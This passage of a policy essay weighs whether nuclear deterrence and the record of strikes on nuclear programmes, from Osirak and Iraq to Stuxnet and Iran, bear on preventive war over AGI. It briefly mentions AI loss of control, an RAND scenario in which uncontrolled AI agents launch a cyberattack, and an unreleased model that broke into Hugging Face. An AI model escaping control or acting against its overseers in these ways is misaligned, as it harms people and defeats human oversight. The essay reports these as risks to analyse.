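An attacker with a 99.9 per cent success rate against each weapon would still face a 45 per cent chance that at least one of 600 survived. The enemy would then have to launch the surviving weapons and get them past any defences, which improves the attacker's odds. But the attacker would also have to know its success rate in advance, and without realistic tests it could hardly tell 99 per cent from 99.9 per cent.

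The defender can make the attacker's task harder with decoys and random choices. If a commander chooses between two plans by flipping a coin in private, even a superintelligence can't predict the choice from past behaviour. Fearon also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine sensor data well enough for such a strike. If AI made the oceans transparent, countries could move missile submarines into large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy anti-submarine forces.

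The arithmetic in the table might not apply to a cyberattack, which could disable many weapons at once. Fearon proposes that governments disconnect their nuclear command systems more thoroughly from outside networks and protect radio messages with printed tables of random codes. He expects most cyber damage to be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim repaired its systems.

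Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence would be even harder to build. An enemy could overwhelm it with decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or bypass it. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. A desperate government might even smuggle small nuclear bombs into an enemy's cities. Drug smugglers get past border controls every day, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Such measures could preserve deterrence, but they would make accidents and theft more likely, and Fearon accepts that an arms race to restore deterrence would be dangerous.

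### How much fear the argument removes

Fearon complains that people often credit AGI with any power the laws of physics allow. He argues that if it had godlike powers, racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own leaders with it. The only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it immediately, everywhere, and by force if necessary. If its powers were more limited, nuclear deterrence would still work and a country could survive coming second. To justify a race, AGI would have to be powerful enough to defeat nuclear deterrence and still safe in its owner's hands.

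In the strike calculation, Fearon's argument implies a lower L, the loss a government fears from a rival's AGI. C, the expected cost of attacking a nuclear power, stays as high as before. Both points count against a preventive attack to keep a rival from dominating.

Aschenbrenner's supporters could answer that Fearon underestimates superintelligence. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something that far exceeds human abilities, so he asks what it could not do. His point about coin flips is strong, but his belief that the practical obstacles will remain is closer to an informed guess. A leader may also attack without being certain of success. One who expected national ruin might accept a 45 per cent chance of losing a city. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will shoot first.

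Time is a more serious problem for his argument, because building submarines and changing how they operate can take years. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, points out in the same volume that the Cold War balance became somewhat stable only after a long period of diplomacy and strategic thinking. He warns that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. Fearon's response to such concerns is that factories have to build new weapons and armed forces have to learn to use them. This delay affects both sides, but a defender might need only more decoys and better codes, while the attacker would need enough new weapons to destroy an entire arsenal.

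AI might also defeat a country without disabling its missiles. Fearon admits he has no answer if AGI can brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders or the people who control its nuclear weapons. He thinks it fanciful that a machine could persuade huge majorities to support whatever its owner wanted, and expects AI propaganda to leave people more divided and distrustful. But division could be enough for a rival that only wants to stop a government from acting. Nuclear weapons are also a poor deterrent against a slow influence campaign that nobody can trace.

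Nuclear weapons also do not protect every interest. Fearon thinks better targeting and cyberattacks could help a state seize territory that is not vital to a nuclear-armed opponent. China, for example, might use them to disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A government could therefore fear a rival's AGI even if it did not expect to be conquered. Fearon guesses, however, that the technology would favour defenders once both sides had it.

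The essay's largest gap is loss of control. Fearon writes that he has no "considered views" on artificial entities with their own agency, so he does not address Yudkowsky's reason for wanting a ban. Retaliation deters governments because they have people and cities to lose, but an AI system beyond human control might value neither. Someone who accepts everything Fearon says about missiles can still think that superintelligence would kill everyone, but would also have to accept that bombing a nuclear power to prevent superintelligence remains extremely dangerous.

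### When false beliefs are enough

Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how close it really is. Even if a disarming strike will never work, a government may attack because it believes its rival will soon be able to carry one out. A government that wrongly thinks AI has made it invulnerable may take reckless risks. Fearon's reasoning can therefore prevent a war only if leaders know it and find it convincing.

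Mueller is fairly optimistic about deterrence in general. Many states have hated each other without fighting, and he sees no reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes over AI unless leaders believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. A successful securitising move would convince them of this. He also observes that major wars have often involved poor decisions by clever leaders with reasonably good information, so better intelligence about AI would be of limited help.

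### Whether speed or uncertainty is the greater danger

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the most dangerous period comes before AGI, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty about each other contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The longer this period lasts, the more chances governments have to misjudge each other. She therefore argues that faster progress could be safer if rivals could track it.

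Kreps also hopes that AGI would help leaders avoid mistakes. Governments might use it to simulate how an opponent would interpret a blockade or new sanctions. Rivals could agree on common methods for these simulations while keeping their own systems. If both sides expected roughly the same consequences, they would be less likely to misunderstand each other.

Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because competitors cut corners. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies at the time of his writing that let them relax their safeguards if rivals did. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks. He fears the same haste in military systems, which could lead to a "flash war" in which automated weapons react to each other faster than people can intervene, as trading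 programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010.

Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, although similar systems might come sooner. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's forecast.

That progress has not brought the openness that Kreps's argument depends on. She assumes that governments could observe test results, the scale of training runs or similar signs of ability. But outsiders learned what OpenAI's unreleased research model could do only because the model broke into Hugging Face. Kreps concedes that a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that keeps its progress secret. A secret race would therefore involve both the uncertainty that Kreps fears and the haste that worries Brundage.

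AI can also create misunderstandings. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The analyst's report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Kreps had warned that such errors could cause escalation if officials trusted them, and wanted armed forces to agree beforehand on how to handle them.

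Their disagreement matters for a pause. Kreps's reasoning implies that a pause without inspections to show each side what the other was doing could be dangerous, because it would prolong the uncertain period before AGI. Brundage wants common safety standards, and ways to check compliance, in place before a crisis. He would enforce the standards mainly by controlling access to chips and trade, and would have a coalition threaten military action in extreme cases. He thinks such a threat differs from an ordinary preventive attack because it responds to the breach of a known rule.

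### What Beijing seems to want

The available evidence suggests that China does not want AGI as much as Silicon Valley does, although American arguments for urgency often assume that it does. Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal. According to an article in the policy journal American Affairs, perhaps the most influential view in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology, much like electricity. Others in China expect AGI to come from robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world, rather than from ever-larger language models.

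Spending is consistent with this difference. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, the four largest American cloud and internet companies announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Chinese companies are also hurrying to build strong models, but they put less emphasis on AGI as a single turning point. Chip controls limit what they can buy, so their lower spending is only weak evidence of what they want.

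Beijing can follow closely behind, as Mueller suggested it might. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes Chinese laboratories as months behind American ones at a fraction of the cost. Chan explains that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, for instance, have saved money partly by redesigning the part of a language model that relates words to one another so that it needs much less computing power. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use AGI built by an American company.

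Chinese leaders could lose interest in following if they believed an AI system was about to improve itself too quickly for anyone to catch up. CNAS describes Chinese thinking about AGI as mixed and still developing, so their present attitude could change. Outsiders also rely mostly on public plans and company behaviour, which might not reveal a secret programme.

The United States and China could each misread the other's ordinary technology policy. The Star reports that Jacob Stokes cited China's progress in robotics when he warned of a surprise breakthrough, but China has many industrial reasons to build robots. A China-US Focus article interprets American policy since 2019 as a drive for leadership in AGI, although President Trump's 2019 executive order dealt with AI in general.

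### What American officials believe

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how ideas about AGI reached the Biden administration. Some officials came from circles that had long studied catastrophic risks from AI. After ChatGPT appeared, many in Washington policy circles came to think that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to the first country to have it. These are the beliefs that make a preventive attack most tempting, yet Biden's officials responded with export controls and diplomacy.

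The Trump administration's beliefs are harder to identify. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed models that anyone can download, which a government would be unlikely to do if it expected advanced AI to decide who dominates the world. A year later, officials were holding back the release of American models on security grounds. Views in Congress also differ. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced legislation to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

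Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the belief in lasting dominance. It argues that AI development has no end point and that competitors can copy each advance, and it cites estimates that the American lead has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. It also notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Like Abiri's figures, this evidence concerns past leads and can't rule out a decisive one later.

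In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both countries. A leader who expects the winner of the AI race to dominate permanently would be hard to persuade, particularly without good evidence that the other side was holding back.

### What players did in exercises

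Leaders have not yet faced a crisis over AGI, so researchers have used games to study how people might respond. In Intelligence Rising, players usually form four teams representing governments and technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that government teams that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leading team from deploying transformative AI. The game's developers based their conclusions on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. These observations are useful, but players don't face the consequences of a real war.

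RAND's crisis exercises each last two hours and have 10 to 16 participants. Predd and colleagues ran one scenario, Two Moonshots, six times. Players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then they heard that an American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's programme or speed up America's. Those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Fewer than 100 people took part, and RAND chose them for their experience, so the results can't show how common these views are among officials. The results, though, suggest that people given the same intelligence may recommend either a deal or a confrontation, depending on what they already believe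 about AGI.

In another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, a huge cyberattack hit the United States and nobody knew who was responsible. Predd and colleagues ran it four times. Players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own. They learned only after about a week of game time that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack. By then, a real government that blamed China could have retaliated and started a war over an attack China had not made.

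## What the record of attacks on nuclear programmes shows

Since the Second World War, governments have had to decide whether to attack a rival's weapons research on uncertain evidence. In 1942 and 1943 the Allies repeatedly attacked Vemork, a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, which German physicists wanted for a reactor. The first commandos failed, saboteurs later damaged the plant, and in November 1943 bombers dropped hundreds of bombs on it. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* says that raid set production back by a few months. When the Germans tried to ship the equipment and heavy water home, saboteurs sank the ferry. Germany turned out to have no serious bomb programme, so the danger was much smaller than the Allies had feared when they took these risks.

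### Which programmes governments attacked or nearly attacked

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They counted consideration as serious if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised an attack that never happened, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private. They included only targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons.

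Fuhrmann and Kreps found that attacks and near-attacks were more likely when the two countries had fought before, when the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. The estimated effect of past fighting was nearly three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Other researchers reran that part of the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figures, which confirms the arithmetic but not the choice of cases.

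Attacks on nuclear programmes are rare, and most took place during wars already under way. Fuhrmann and Kreps counted 16 between 1942 and 2007, many of them in the Second World War, the Iran-Iraq War and the Gulf War of 1991. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) notes that only two came in peacetime, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. It presumably treats American missile strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 as a continuation of the Gulf War. Sixteen attacks in a handful of conflicts is a small sample, and several followed from the same decision to fight.

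Sobek, Foster and Robison studied armed conflict more broadly and also found a link with nuclear weapons programmes. A programme gives rivals a reason to settle old grievances by force before the country gets the bomb. But hostility can lead a country to seek the bomb and also lead its enemies to attack, so some of these conflicts would probably have happened even without a weapons programme.

Surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of retaliation did not deter states from attacking, and that fear of international condemnation made no visible difference either. Yet Fuhrmann writes that American officials spared Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe. He also writes that India held back from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because its officials feared condemnation. Indira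 Gandhi approved that attack but called it off at the last minute.

With so few attacks to study, a statistical test could easily miss an influence that mattered in particular cases. The sample also leaves out nuclear-armed targets, so the result is little help in judging whether fear of nuclear retaliation deters an attack. Decisions about whether to attack American or Chinese data centres would depend heavily on that fear.

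### Why Washington and Moscow held back

President Kennedy feared that China's ideological fervour would make it more aggressive once it had the bomb. His officials considered sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland and using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese nuclear plants. In July 1963 an American envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action against the programme, but he showed no interest. In 1964 a State Department planner concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify the risks of an attack. He also doubted that American intelligence had found all the important sites.

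In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China tested one a month later, sooner than American analysts had expected. The bomb used uranium, but the analysts had expected plutonium, so an American attack might have hit the wrong plants. China did not become the reckless nuclear power Kennedy had imagined, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

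The Soviet Union considered attacking China in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River. A Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 but had few weapons that could reach Soviet cities. Soviet leaders would have risked a long war with the world's most populous country, and the Nixon administration let Soviet leaders know that it opposed an attack.

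Historians disagree about whether the Soviet leaders meant to attack or only wanted to frighten Beijing into negotiating. China agreed to border talks that autumn, but it kept its nuclear weapons and built more. The Soviet threat is the closest precedent for threatening a nuclear-armed country over AI, and it had at most limited success. Agreeing to border talks is a much smaller concession than giving up a strategic technology.

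The crisis with North Korea began when international inspectors found irregularities at its nuclear plants and asked for special inspections. North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared plans to bomb the reactor complex at Yongbyon. William Perry, the defence secretary, later said that American leaders "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". American officials already suspected that North Korea had enough plutonium for one or two bombs, and a strike could not reliably destroy plutonium they had not located.

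North Korea also had thousands of artillery pieces within reach of Seoul, and American commanders expected a war to kill hundreds of thousands of people. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and helped make the Agreed Framework possible. Under it, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel and the promise of new reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years without a war, but the deal collapsed in 2002 and North Korea tested a bomb four years later.

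Other governments dropped such plans too. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant, and the United States did not respond positively. *Nuclear Facilities as Targets of Military Attack* (Dolzikova, 2025) also describes American plans in the same decade to attack Kahuta, and Egyptian and Soviet discussions in the 1960s about attacking Israel's plant at Dimona. The number of abandoned plans suggests that leaders are often drawn to the idea of a preventive attack until they look more closely at what might happen afterwards.

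### The dispute over Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iranian aircraft had damaged it slightly the previous September. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, said that if Israel had stood by, Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and brought about "another Holocaust". Iraq had fought Israel in earlier wars, but it was now at war with Iran and could do little to retaliate. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The UN Security Council condemned it, but Israel suffered no lasting penalty.

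Many strategists came to see the raid as a model for stopping a weapons programme by force with few bad consequences. The Arms Control Association describes how Iraqi records captured after 2003 led others to doubt this. Their doubts concern both what Saddam was doing before the attack and what he did after it.

Saddam wanted nuclear weapons eventually, but he had not ordered a full programme. CNAS (2012) quotes the scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who found that Iraq's efforts on the eve of the raid were "both directionless and disorganized". Inspectors were monitoring the Osirak reactor, and its design made it poorly suited to producing plutonium for bombs. According to Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 Belfer Center brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Iraq meant to use it to gain experience that it could later apply to a better one free of inspections.

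Three months after the Osirak raid, Saddam set up a secret weapons programme with its own staff, generous funding and a clear order to build a bomb. Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike* (2011) quotes Braut-Hegghammer's conclusion that foreign governments then lost sight of the work and had no influence over it. Ten years later Iraq was close to having a bomb. Payne reports that the political scientist Dan Reiter studied Osirak and similar strikes and concluded that they "generally fail".

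Defenders of the raid can point out that Iraq lost its reactor, that France declined to replace it, and that Iraqi scientists turned to enriching uranium, which was harder and took longer. Braut-Hegghammer accepts this in *Revisiting Osirak* but calls the effects mixed, because the raid also started a covert programme.

The disagreement therefore depends on what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. If he would have ordered a bomb during his long war with Iran anyway, the raid delayed it, but if he would have let the project drift, the raid caused the weapons programme it was meant to prevent. Iraqi records show that his plans were vague in 1981, which supports the second view, but they cannot show what he would have decided later.

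The Osirak raid did not by itself keep Iraq from the bomb. Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990, and the war and inspections that followed ended his nuclear programme. If he had not invaded, Osirak might now be the standard example of a strike that backfired.

### Iraq in 2003 and the cost of a false belief

Coalition bombers attacked Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991, but they missed many of their targets and did not know that others existed. UN inspectors uncovered and dismantled much more after the war. In January 1993 the United States fired missiles at the Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing the inspections. The strike badly set back one of Iraq's methods of enriching uranium. In December 1998 American and British forces bombed Iraq for the same reason, but hit only one target linked to the nuclear programme.

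The 1998 strikes on Iraq are closer to enforcing an AI pause than the raid on Osirak was, because Iraq was legally required to accept inspectors. They also show how enforcement can cut off the information it depends on. The inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years, so American analysts had to work with satellite pictures, intercepted purchases and defectors, some of whom were lying.

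In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Their main evidence was a shipment of aluminium tubes that most of them thought Iraq wanted for centrifuges. Experts at the Energy Department thought, correctly, that the tubes were for artillery rockets. Inspectors returned in November, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. An American-led search team reported in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended the programme in 1991 and not restarted it.

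Intelligence agencies had underestimated Iraq before 1991, and many analysts were determined not to do so again. They took missing evidence as a sign of concealment, which is hard to disprove. Saddam encouraged the mistake by staying vague about his weapons, because he wanted Iran to fear them. Officials whom DeepSeek surprised in 2025 might overcorrect in the same way and assume that the next quiet period at a Chinese AI laboratory hides a breakthrough.

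The false belief was only one cause of the war. The attacks of September 2001 had greatly raised the loss that American leaders feared (L), and many of them expected an easy victory, which made the cost of attacking (C) look small. In the strike calculation, doubtful evidence was then enough to favour an attack. Debs and Monteiro used Iraq to illustrate their theory that states sometimes attack without proof. The war cost far more than its planners had expected and eliminated no nuclear programme.

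### Syria and the covert campaign against Iran

Four years later President Bush had better evidence about Syria and was more cautious. Israel had obtained photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, where North Koreans were helping Syria build a reactor. Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, asked Bush to bomb it. American agencies were confident that it was a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Bush thought the bombing would be easy but that an unannounced attack on a sovereign country "would create severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor itself in September 2007.

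Syria did not retaliate. It bulldozed the site and never rebuilt the reactor. Israel did not admit responsibility until 2018, which made it easier for President Assad to do nothing without losing face. Silence seems to matter in other cases too. *Turning a Blind Eye* (Horschig 2024) covers preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023 and finds that foreign governments mostly reacted when the victim complained publicly, and then usually only with words.

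Horschig's dataset also includes covert operations. Assassinations were the most common, followed by air strikes, sabotage, cyberattacks and, more recently, drones. The total has risen over time, and much of the recent increase comes from Israel's suspected campaign against Iran. *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* lists the killing of several nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020, drone attacks on military and centrifuge sites, and the Stuxnet worm.

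The United States and Israel are widely believed to have created the Stuxnet computer worm, though neither has admitted it. The worm changed the speed of centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, while showing their operators normal readings. Around the end of 2009 it damaged about 1,000 centrifuges. American officials later told reporters that it had delayed Iran by up to two years, but several outside analysts thought the delay was much shorter. Iran replaced the centrifuges, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

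Stuxnet provoked no war, which makes it the best precedent for the early, covert steps that supporters of MAIM propose. But covert sabotage is safer when the victim can ignore it or blame an accident, whereas deterrence requires the victim to know who will attack and why. If a government announced that it would sabotage a forbidden training run, its rival would find it harder to stay silent after an attack.

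### What the strikes on Iran achieved

In January 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an open attack on Iran was less likely than press reports suggested. Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly, and Iran had spread its programme over many sites, some of them possibly secret. Israel's leaders had long described an Iranian bomb as a threat to their country's existence, but Israel did not bomb Iran's enrichment plants until 2025.

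Israel and Iran attacked each other with missiles and aircraft in 2024, so by 2025 they had the history of violence that usually precedes strikes on nuclear programmes. Israel had also badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iran's air defences, which made an attack less risky. Iran had meanwhile enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, which increased the perceived danger. The lower risk probably affected the timing of Israel's attack that year as much as any new fear did.

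Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Israel called its attack "preemptive", according to The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?* By the usual definitions it was preventive, because no Iranian nuclear attack was imminent. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a bomb. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after 12 days.

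President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment sites. An early American military assessment put the delay to the nuclear programme at only a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Observers generally agreed that the damage to buildings and centrifuges was severe, but nobody outside Iran could say what had happened to the country's roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

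The delay did not satisfy the attackers for long, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again. Trump's goals ranged from destroying Iran's ballistic missiles to ensuring that it could never have a nuclear weapon (Sullivan, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, 2026). By mid-June the two sides had a preliminary peace deal, but in July American forces were bombing Iran again. American intelligence analysts did not expect the strikes to soften Tehran's demands, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

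Experts quoted in August said the main nuclear sites were badly damaged but that Iran might still have enough enriched uranium, if processed further, for up to ten bombs (Ynet, *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*, 2026). Iran was also disrupting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, a form of retaliation that Fuhrmann had considered possible more than a decade earlier. By late August the war was draining American military stocks and political support (Ben Ari, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*, 2026).

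Iran's leaders seem to have gained confidence from surviving. In September, American assessments described in Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) suggested that the leaders believed they now better understood their own military strengths and the limits of American pressure. That month, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026), a new report raised alarm about a nuclear site at Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike.

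The strikes have also left foreign governments knowing less about the programme. In June 2026 the IAEA said that it had no information on Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium (Ynet's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026)). On 13 November it told member states that it was "increasingly concerned" about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had not allowed inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in 2025.

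The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, which set back its ability to produce more material. It is unclear whether they also made an Iranian bomb less likely. Iran may have lost the will or the means to build one, or it may be enriching its remaining uranium at an undiscovered site. Outsiders can badly misjudge a programme they can no longer see, as they did with Iraq in the 1980s and again after 1998.

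### The cases compared

| Case | Fear | Intelligence | Expected retaliation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China, 1963–64 | A more aggressive China | Partial; wrong about the type of bomb | A wider war in Asia | No attack; China tested a bomb |
| USSR and China, 1969 | A hostile, nuclear-armed neighbour | China's bomb was known | A long war, perhaps nuclear | No attack; border talks |
| US and North Korea, 1994 | A North Korean bomb | Good on the reactor, poor on plutonium | Devastation of Seoul | No attack; an eight-year freeze |
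| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | National destruction | Good on the site, poor on Iraq's plans | Slight | Reactor destroyed; secret programme begun |
| US and Iraq, 2003 | Weapons in the hands of Saddam or terrorists | Wrong | Manageable | No programme found; a long war |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | A secret bomb programme | Very good on the site | Moderate, reduced by silence | Reactor never rebuilt |
| Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | An Iranian bomb | Very detailed | Slight | A short delay |
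| Israel, US and Iran, June 2025 | An Iranian bomb | Good on known sites | Missiles, but less than before | Heavy damage; inspectors shut out |
| Israel, US and Iran, 2026 | An Iranian bomb and missiles | Poor on the uranium | Regional attacks | More damage; programme unresolved |

Strong fear appears in almost every case in the table, including those in which nobody attacked. Expected retaliation better distinguishes the cases that led to an attack from those that didn't. States usually attacked when they thought the other side could do little in return, and they held back when they expected a major war. Nine cases are too few to prove a rule, and leaders may have exaggerated the risks afterwards to justify doing nothing. Still, the pattern gives reason to doubt that the statistical finding on retaliation would apply to great powers.

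Good intelligence helped attackers hit a building, but it did not let them predict what the other government would do next. Iraq and Syria each lost a single reactor to an Israeli air raid, after which Iraq intensified its nuclear programme while Syria gave up.

The Belfer Center brief offers a possible explanation. A country at an early stage may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, or may fail to find a foreign supplier. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and its scientists and officials have more reason to insist on rebuilding. Results vary for countries between these stages. Syria fits the first description and Iran the second, but Iraq in 1981 was also at an early stage, so the target's politics and the threats it faces must also matter.

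### How far the record applies to AI

No known attack has stopped the nuclear programme of a state that already had nuclear weapons. In the cases Fuhrmann surveyed, only Iraq tried to hit such a programme, by firing Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 Gulf War, but the missiles landed nowhere near it. Libya wanted to attack Dimona in 1981 but found no partner. Some prominent Americans called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but no president ordered them.

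Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack on their owner. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers, including some that could carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival and wanted to reduce the air raids on its cities. An American or Chinese leader who bombed the other country's data centres would be starting a war, and would have to guess how much that country would tolerate.

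On paper, China fits the profile of a country whose programme others would consider attacking. It is authoritarian, its interests diverge from those of the United States, and the two fought each other in Korea. The factors that made attacks on Iraq and Syria practical are mostly missing:

- Neither country had nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both have large arsenals.
- Each had one reactor that mattered most, while American and Chinese companies train models in many places.
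- Both relied on foreign builders, while the United States and China have the engineers to rebuild for themselves.
- Neither could do serious harm to Israel in return, while the United States and China could attack each other's cities, satellites and trade.

The Belfer Center's reasoning supports the same conclusion. Both countries already know how to build advanced AI, so an attack would be more likely to harden their resolve than to persuade them that the work was too difficult.

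In one respect, AI resembles the nuclear programmes that attackers managed to disrupt. Its most advanced chips come from a few factories, above all in Taiwan, much as Germany's wartime nuclear programme relied on heavy water from Vemork in Norway, which the Allies attacked. A strike on a chip factory could slow AI development far more than the loss of a data centre, but it would also damage the attacker's own economy and could start a war over Taiwan.

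An attacker would also have to decide when to strike. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that peacetime strikes caused modest delays, and that the successful ones came well before the target was close to building a bomb. Such early strikes are also the hardest to justify, because the threat is still distant. With AI, an early strike might mean bombing a half-built data centre that its owner could plausibly say was for medical research or online services. If the attacker waited for clearer evidence, the developer might already have trained and copied the model.

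There is no example of a government attacking an equal to stop a technology it feared. Some people who want a ban on superintelligence would answer that the danger is greater than anything in the nuclear record, and leaders who came to believe this might accept risks that Johnson and Clinton refused. But Begin also believed that his people's survival was at stake, and the country his government attacked could do little in return.

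The record is more relevant to countries without nuclear weapons. If a company built a forbidden data centre in a small state that had weak defences and relied on foreign chips, members of a pause agreement could cut off its supplies or destroy the site at much less risk than if the state had nuclear weapons. Iraq and Syria were in roughly that position. Any state that expected to be treated this way would have a reason to hide its AI work, seek the protection of a nuclear power, or try to get nuclear weapons of its own.

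## What past bans and moratoria on strategic technologies show

Supporters of an AI pause want governments to maintain it by agreement and to use force only as a last resort. Governments have made such agreements before, covering nuclear tests, biological weapons, battleships and all of Germany's armed forces. Writers on AI mostly look to the nuclear examples. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Together they cover the early years of a powerful technology, strategy between rivals, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety rules.

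Hatz finds that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, since a failed nuclear policy may show what to avoid. But nobody can check what would have happened under a different nuclear policy. Hatz also warns that AI is developing so quickly that the most suitable comparison may change before researchers finish studying it.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

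Pausing AI would cost more than pausing nuclear energy would have in the 1940s, because companies all over the world already make money from AI, while nobody then knew what nuclear energy would be worth to the economy. Governments also owned the early nuclear programmes and could order them to stop, but to pause AI they would have to restrain private companies and their investors. A thief can also copy a trained model, which is impossible with plutonium.

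Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that once a country has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack, more weapons add little to its security. AI has no obvious point at which a country could feel that it had enough. By 1946 the public had also seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, while the worst dangers of AI are still predictions. But Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did then, and have less sharply opposed interests.

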